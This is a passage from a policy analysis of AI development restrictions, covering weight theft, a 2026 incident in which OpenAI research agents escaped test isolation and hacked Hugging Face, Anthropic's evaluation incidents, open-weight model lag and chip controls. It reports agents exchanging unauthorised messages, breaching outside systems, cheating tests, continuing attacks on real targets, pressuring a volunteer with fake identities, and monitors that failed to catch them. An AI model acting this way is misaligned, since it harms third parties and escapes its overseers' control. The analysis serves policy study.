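The calculation also poses a problem for supporters of development restrictions. A halt to new training would leave existing models with the same 11% chance of theft, though it would prevent the theft of more capable models that companies would otherwise have built.

The risk of theft grows with the number of developers. If three companies each have a comparable model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each month, the chance that at least one is stolen within a year is about 30%. One careless company can undo much of the benefit of the others' precautions, so a rule that binds only some companies reduces the risk by much less than its coverage suggests.

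### Security conditions and the single misuser

Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator could make security a condition of the licence and refuse any model whose developer falls short of SL3 or SL4. Almost all frontier developers want to sell their models, so this could give them a powerful incentive to invest in security.

The regulator would have to check the companies' claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information assess whole companies, including their protection against theft and their internal use of models. It defines four levels of assurance, the lowest of which is the best that the industry achieves today. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For some years, a regulator would therefore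 rely partly on what companies chose to tell the auditors.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. A thief can take the weights before the developer applies for a licence, and a regulator who discovers poor security during the application cannot undo the months of exposure. The developer cannot fix the problem quickly either, because some measures, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues began with those measures for that reason. The security conditions would have to apply from the start of training to be effective. A government that imposed them that early would be restricting development, if only mildly, but it would not also have to cap training compute or require approval for each run.

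The other reply is that a few skilled thieves are a smaller danger than millions of users. The people who would gain most from a dangerous model, such as an extremist with no training in biology, are the least able to steal one. Anyone who can defeat SL3 defences already has expert hackers. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, because publishing it would also give it to the state's rivals.

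This is convincing for harms that grow with the number of people misusing a model, such as fraud. Preventing general release prevents nearly all of the damage, even if a model is occasionally stolen.

It is less comforting where one misuser is enough, as might be the case with an engineered pandemic. Suppose that one in a million people with an unrestricted model would try to use it for a mass-casualty attack. If ten million people could download the weights, about ten of them would try. Among fifty thieves chosen at random from the same population, the chance that any would try is only 0.005%. People who steal dangerous models are not a random sample, though, so suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the thieves would attempt such an attack or pass the model to somebody who would. Multiplied by the 11.4% chance of theft, this gives a chance of about 0.57% a year, or 1 in 175.

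On these invented figures, a refusal still does a lot of good because it replaces several expected attempts with a small chance of one. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how bad an attack would be. If an attempt would kill a million people, a 0.57% chance means 5,700 expected deaths a year from a model the public was never allowed to use. The stronger security in the table would reduce that to about 1,200.

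The result depends most on whether the thieves keep the weights to themselves. Anyone who receives a copy can share it, and once the weights are public, the effect is the same as if the developer had released them, except that nobody has had time to prepare. In the example, if one theft in five ended with the weights online, there would be a 2.3% chance each year of the general release the regulator had refused.

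Not training the model would reduce all of its figures to zero, but the benefit would last only until someone else trained a model with the same abilities. If a foreign developer was six months behind and intended to publish its weights, a domestic restriction would have prevented six months of exposure to theft but also deprived defenders of six months of use.

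## The OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had stolen the model or told it to attack anyone. It was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so even if releases had required a licence, the company would have had no reason to apply for one.

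### The intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives a model software to break into and hidden text to retrieve as proof. Many agents, each a separate running copy of a model, worked on the tasks in an environment that OpenAI had set up to keep them off the internet. The agents got past this isolation and began looking for the answers on other organisations' computers.

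OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the main actor as a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the frontier version of GPT-5.6. That account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which OpenAI had not authorised |
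| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an investigation, make repairs and let testing resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and extend their access |
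| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face detected the attack first, with the help of its AI monitoring. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

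The agents ran code on 41 of those servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

The agents also made a smaller intrusion into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that they had used four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

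The attack was larger than it first appeared. METR investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

This effort did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already found a way to cheat that OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted, but they had read a public description of stricter marking and kept going. Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

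When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack using leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked its requests because the records it sent contained real attack commands. It had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead. The safeguards on released models therefore hindered the victim, while the attacking models ran with reduced safeguards.

### The part played by GPT-5.6 Sol

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the administration cleared for broad release on 8 July, were also taking the hacking test and played a smaller part in the attack. They repeated one of the break-in techniques and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers get to measure the most the model could do.

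The incident is weak evidence against the decision to clear GPT-5.6, because the public version had more protection. In a test that OpenAI built afterward, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But customers who build their own products on a model may not use the same instructions, and a low rate in one test does not rule out that determined users could get around the safeguards.

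The episode shows how little a release approval covers. Officials cleared a combination of weights and safeguards for sale, but the same weights remained available inside OpenAI without the safeguards.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions into outside organisations, the earliest in April. A contractor had built the tests. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

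- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It then used a security company's login details to get further into that company's systems.
- **An internal research model**, which Anthropic did not plan to release, broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

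Anthropic had reached two organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then screened about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

All four of these cases happened in the kind of test Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, though only one involved a model it meant to keep in-house. A release licence would make such tests compulsory and probably more common, so a careless licensing system could add to this risk.

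Agents have also acted without authorization in government tests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents were allowed to use the internet. They took 17 unapproved actions, 15 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

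### What each rule would have changed

**A release licence** would have had no direct effect on the research model, but it could have helped indirectly, through GPT-5.6. If OpenAI had needed to report recent security failures to get that model approved, officials could have asked about the May and June warnings and delayed the launch until they had an answer. OpenAI badly wanted to launch, so it would have had a strong incentive to answer. But the people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, so OpenAI could not have reported it to officials.

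**Mandatory security standards for testing** fit the facts best. They could require a developer to check that each test is isolated, watch agents while they work and stop a run if it cannot explain an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also now expects staff to pause an activity after a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule might have stopped the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, if staff had rated that alert as severe.

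Such standards would not have guaranteed safety. OpenAI had checked the test environment beforehand, but the agents used weaknesses that nobody knew about. An inspector with a checklist would probably have passed the environment too. Monitoring is more useful because it can reveal an escape even when no one foresaw the method.

The effect of requiring **training approval** would have depended on the rule's details. OpenAI trained the research model in May and June using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A rule that counted only the computing power used for pre-training might have missed this stage. A regulator who reviewed the plan in advance would have seen a model about as large as one OpenAI was preparing to sell, and might well have approved it.

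Requiring OpenAI to seek permission again partway through training would have been more useful. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training rewarded some of them for it. A regulator with measurements of this trend could have stopped the run before the hacking tests. But OpenAI discovered the trend only afterwards, so the rule would also have had to require the company to look for it.

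A training halt that began before May would have prevented the main intrusion, because the research model would not have existed. But a halt does not stop companies from testing the models they already have. The halt would have had to begin before Anthropic's January case to prevent that one too, and it would also have kept Mythos 5 from the people using it for cyber defence.

Security standards for testing are a mild restriction on development, so the incident is a good argument for regulating development but a much weaker one for stopping it.

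### Whether better test security would be enough

Many of the facts support treating these events as failures of test security. IST found that in all the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, some safeguards were off, nobody was watching in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Companies can change all three conditions without giving up research. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. The known damage was also limited, and a halt would sacrifice a lot to address faults that engineers can repair.

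Anthropic first took much the same view, describing its cases in July as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It later revised that judgment. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that excused continuing. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

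Monitoring has limits as well. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the records of its incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they classed the whole exercise as a simulation on the basis of that reasoning. OpenAI's estimate of an extra day's warning is also a self-assessment, made after the company had studied the attack.

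Even if each agent behaves much better, the risk can still be sizeable when there are many agents. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 1% chance of starting an attack, at least one attack would be almost certain. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one attack (1 − 0.9999^1000). In July, a single success mattered more than usual because agents shared their discoveries.

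*AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argues that robust containment will probably take years to develop, while AI abilities are improving much faster. It expects more escapes unless companies slow development. The newsletter doesn't measure either rate, and some evidence weighs against its argument. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, so behaviour improved while development continued. But 30% is still far too high for a system that relies on the model to behave well.

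For models like those of mid-2026, strict rules on testing seem proportionate. The case for a halt depends on the prediction that later models will defeat containment and monitoring faster than developers can improve them. The July incident makes that prediction more believable, since the agents defeated a barrier that OpenAI had tested, but it can't show how fast models or safeguards will improve.

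### Powerful models at work inside their developers

Hacking tests are a small part of what companies do with unreleased models. Developers also use their strongest models to write software, run experiments and help build the next generation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026).

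An agent doing this work often needs access to things a test environment is supposed to withhold, such as real code, computing power and internal documents. A developer can't solve the problem by cutting off all access, because the agent would then be of little use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined what such agents could do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored these models. In a related exercise, Anthropic let a tester work inside the company for three weeks, playing a hostile Claude. Wiblin, who interviewed METR about the report, describes the tester's task as getting away with a rogue AI operation.

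METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could yet keep one going against a serious effort to shut it down, but expected this to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face attack came about four months after METR's assessment period ended. It involved hundreds of agents working together for days without permission, though OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening.

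METR assessed companies at a point in time instead of waiting for a product launch. A regulator would have to do the same to cover internal models. METR had much weaker powers than a regulator, though. Any company could have withdrawn without explanation, and METR let companies remove confidential details. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant.

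### Whether licensing would keep more models in-house

A strict release licence could make internal use more common. A developer can profit from a model by selling access or by using it for research. Licensing makes selling access slower and less certain but doesn't affect research use, so research use becomes relatively more attractive. Selling access also takes up chips that researchers want and lets rivals collect the model's answers for distillation.

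For example, imagine that a developer could earn $10 billion by selling access to a model, but that the chips needed to serve customers would be worth $7 billion if researchers had them instead. The developer would sell. If a slow review let a competitor launch first and forced the price down by half, sales would bring in only $5 billion, and the developer would do better to keep the model to itself. (These figures are invented.)

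The main reply is that most developers can't afford to give up the revenue. In the same example, a model that could have earned $20 billion would still bring in $10 billion after the price fell, so the company would still apply for a licence. Prices do fall quickly. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, an analysis by the business payments company Ramp, found that the effective price of AI use had dropped 41% from its peak in March 2026. That makes delay expensive, but it also gives companies a strong reason to submit convincing applications early.

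Ramp's figures on demand can support either side. Frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45% of the tokens that businesses processed with AI, so a company that withheld its best models would risk losing much of that business to competitors. But the other 55% went to cheaper models, so a developer might cover its costs by selling those while keeping its strongest models for its own research.

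The Hugging Face case is not evidence that licensing leads developers to keep models in-house. OpenAI began training its new research models in May, before the government intervened in June, and Anthropic says it routinely tests prototypes that it does not plan to release. Developers already have their own reasons for keeping some models private. Lost revenue probably limits the practice today, but it will be less of a deterrent if AI takes over more of the research, because each month of exclusive use will then be worth more.

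A government could reduce the incentive by applying some of the same duties to internal models, as some bills in Congress would. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, proposes outside auditors for all internal use, mandatory logs of what untested models do and mandatory reports of serious incidents. Existing reporting rules have gaps. European duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they may not cover OpenAI's research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

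Reporting would burden developers much less than a halt, and it would help most when the victim had noticed nothing. Hugging Face had its own AI monitoring and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic reviewed its records and told them.

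## Kimi and other Chinese models published for download

An American release licence would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October it followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version with further post-training and about 3 trillion weights, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Customers could use the new model through Moonshot's online service from 23 October, and on 4 November the company published the weights for anyone to download.

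Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best American models. At launch it scored 55 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

### What publication makes permanent

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban customers, add safeguards or switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. If Moonshot deleted its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, every downloaded copy would still work.

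Safeguards aren't reliable once a model's weights are published. As with stolen weights, anyone who runs a copy can leave off the developer's monitors and classifiers, which are separate from the model. They can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and AISI finds that this is often easy.

Some open-weight models are released with weak safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness in Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*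 (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

A regulator judging an open-weight release should therefore test the model without its safeguards, because criminals can run it that way. The regulator also has to get the decision right the first time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning to Canada's House of Commons that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

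Open-weight models also appeal to users because no company or government can take them away. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work. Hugging Face relied on such a model in July, when hosted models refused to help it analyse the attack on its servers.

### Measuring the distance from the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

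On 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, the same calculation gave 64 days. The gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. The number therefore measures how old the best downloadable ability is, not how long Moonshot would need to match the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also compares current models with earlier ones, but only on hacking ability. Its index combines about fifteen tests, which mostly cover writing code to exploit a known flaw, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. They warn that some scores rest on only a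 few tests.

In July, AISI found that models published for download were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched four-month-old models on 70 short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new Kimi performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June.

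| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Publication, 4 November |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | Release, June |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October |
| AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | Publication, 4 November |

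Timing explains part of the difference between three months and six or seven. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when it was only about four or five months behind the same American models. Epoch AI took its measurement before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Most of the rest probably reflects a real weakness in hacking. In July Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but it failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and those answers may have covered mainly general knowledge and programming. If so, the safeguards that stop Fable from answering hacking questions also kept a competitor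 from copying its hacking skills.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

These figures exclude models that American companies keep to themselves, so Chinese models are further behind the true frontier than the figures show.

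### What a few months' delay is worth

If the United States refuses to license a model with a dangerous ability, people may be able to download a foreign model with the same ability three to seven months later. The wait could be longer than past gaps suggest, because foreign companies can't copy answers from a model that the public never gets to use.

Restricting American models can give defenders a head start, though some people conclude that it is pointless, as Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used its limited release of Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 gave everyone a similar tool.

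The benefit depends on who has the model during the delay. Take a model that finds flaws in common software, and assume that criminals using it would do $800 million of damage a month if nobody had fixed anything. Defenders who have the model fix an eighth of the flaws each month, and the damage falls in proportion. These figures are invented:

| Delay before criminals get the ability | Total damage if defenders have the model meanwhile | Total damage if nobody has it |
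|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 3 months | $1.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 5 months | $0.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 7 months | $0.1 billion | $3.6 billion |

Even the shortest delay prevents more than half of the damage if defenders use it. But if refusing a licence also denies defenders access to the model, the refusal only postpones the damage. A licensing law therefore needs a way to approve limited access quickly, even for a model too dangerous for general release.

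Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack the Firefox browser from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A head start in finding flaws helps least with equipment that is rarely updated, such as old hospital devices.

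Delay helps much less against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. Governments could use the months to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, but writing and enforcing such rules usually takes longer. If a published model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a five-month delay avoids about 0.4 percentage points of risk once, but the 1% annual risk continues after release.

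The delay before open-weight models catch up with frontier models may also be shorter in biology. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open-weight models did about as well.

Foreign models also change the case for licensing American open-weight ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the frontier when Amazon published it on 1 December, and the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. Refusing Ergo a licence would have denied attackers little unless Ergo had abilities Kimi lacked, and would have left American users of open-weight models more dependent on a Chinese one. Regulators can allow for this by assessing how much danger a model adds beyond that of the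 models people can already download. The weakness of this test is that each release raises the baseline for judging the next.

### A halt in one country

A halt confined to American developers raises a similar problem. Whether it works depends on how fast the followers would move without a leader.

Developers behind the frontier benefit from the leaders because they can copy answers and learn which methods work without repeating the failed experiments. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says these models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep opening up new tasks. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. This suggests that Chinese progress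 would slow once there was nothing new to copy.

However, Chinese developers also do original work. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times as large. A halt would also leave existing American models online, so followers could keep copying them until they caught up. Nobody knows how fast they would advance after that, since they have never had to lead.

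The next table shows where foreign developers would stand after a twelve-month American halt. It measures the distance in months of progress at the pace before the halt:

| Followers' pace during the halt | If they start 3 months behind | If they start 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| Half | 3 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| A quarter | Level | 4 months behind |

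If Chinese developers keep their current pace, the halt delays the world's most capable model by three to seven months, the same as refusing a licence would. If their pace halves, the delay is much longer. For example, if they start three months behind, the frontier advances by three months' worth of progress in a year instead of twelve.

Opponents of a one-country halt worry most about who would first surpass the best models that existed when it began. Judging by recent releases, it could be a company that publishes its weights and adds few safeguards. The halt would then have replaced a model that officials could switch off with one that nobody could. Supporters can reply that American developers' unreleased models give them a longer lead than the table assumes. Whatever happens abroad, a halt would also prevent thefts and accidents involving the new models that American companies would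 otherwise have built.

### Chip controls as a restriction on other countries

A government that wants foreign developers to slow down can try to deny them chips, which restricts development in another country without its consent. American rules had limited shipments of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres outside China.

On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule against this practice. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, sets out its main requirements:

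- Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls them directly or indirectly.
- Sellers need new licences to supply advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.
- Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

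*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing. Reuters also reported that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that the gap with competitors could reach nine months.

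A doubled interval would roughly match the "half" row in the table. But the doubling is an anonymous forecast, made within days of the rule taking effect, and it depends on a complete loss of access. The time between major releases is also a crude measure of progress. Moonshot got from Kimi K3 to the much stronger K3.1 Pro in about three months through post-training alone, and Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on a model it already had.

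Earlier controls reportedly failed to keep restricted chips from Chinese companies. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States restricts. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have ended up in China. These are allegations, but they show how hard it is to track a chip after its sale. The new rule relies on data centres and exporters to investigate their own customers, and those companies lose business whenever they find a problem.

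Chinese developers have also made progress with much less computing power. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. The two models score almost the same on its general index, 148 and 150, though GPT-5 came out more than five months earlier. Kimi K2.5 also falls below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a rule covering only larger training runs would not have applied to it.

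Critics of chip controls can point out that the gap in hacking ability narrowed while the controls were in force, and supporters can answer that it might have closed altogether without them. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. The delays reported in November are more direct evidence that computing power matters to these companies. But China is also building its own chip industry, and stricter controls give it more reason to do so.

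### Controls after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A useful chokepoint is something that users or developers need and only a few suppliers provide. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because anyone with a copy can supply them.

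The chips used to train the next model are a better target for controls than models already published for download. Controls on chips cannot withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can delay its successor. Access to American models is another target, because companies that block distillation deny their rivals training material. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that this already works to some extent.

Governments could also try to control the chips that people need to run a published model. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 3 terabytes, which would need roughly eleven of Nvidia's B300 chips. Renting them would cost about $79 an hour at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip-hour given by The Business Times. Few people have such hardware at home, but a criminal group could easily afford to rent it. Checks on customers who rent thousands of chips might prevent an attack on the scale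 of July's, with hundreds of agents working at once, but they would do little to stop someone who rents only eleven.

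## Two halts to research: OpenAI in 2026 and virus studies in 2014

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, although no law required it to. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld money from experiments that could have made certain viruses more dangerous. These were limits on research rather than on the release of a product.

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause began in late July, soon after the company discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

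OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason besides the attack. Early tests suggested that Astra, a model not yet released, might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September and explained that a model with this ability can, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

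OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. Its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety policy, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI wrote this restriction on development itself and can change it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

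The pause covered only part of the company's work:

- **Code and internet tools.** Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The two-week pause applied to the latest models meant for release. OpenAI did not announce a pause in pre-training.
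- **The largest run.** OpenAI held back its biggest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones.
- **Astra and hacking research.** On 18 August many of these projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research moved first.

Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

Before work could restart, it had to meet new security requirements. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of untrusted code and redesigned its networks so that a model could not reach the internet by breaking through a single barrier. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

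### The cost of pausing

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce outputs) uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. If a developer with a fixed number of chips had been using all of them for inference, adding monitoring would leave about 83% of them (1 ÷ 1.2) for inference. A whole training run would lose a smaller share, because it also uses computing power to adjust the model's weights.

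This cost continues after a pause ends. The company also reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Forlini cites experts' estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but these do not cover the pause.

OpenAI later said its pauses had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic, its closest rival, did not join in. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic argued it had no need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

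The pauses probably did not delay GPT-6 Astra by much. Outside testers had scored it by late October, so the delay since late July was at most about three months.

The fate of the largest run is less clear. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described it as still paused on 26 August. In October OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training, but the announcement, as Reuters reported it, did not mention this run specifically. OpenAI may have restarted the run, shrunk it or merged it into other work. It had promised to wait for "more evidence of alignment" without defining how much would be enough, so an outsider could not have judged whether the run was ready.

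### The September pause

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). For the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

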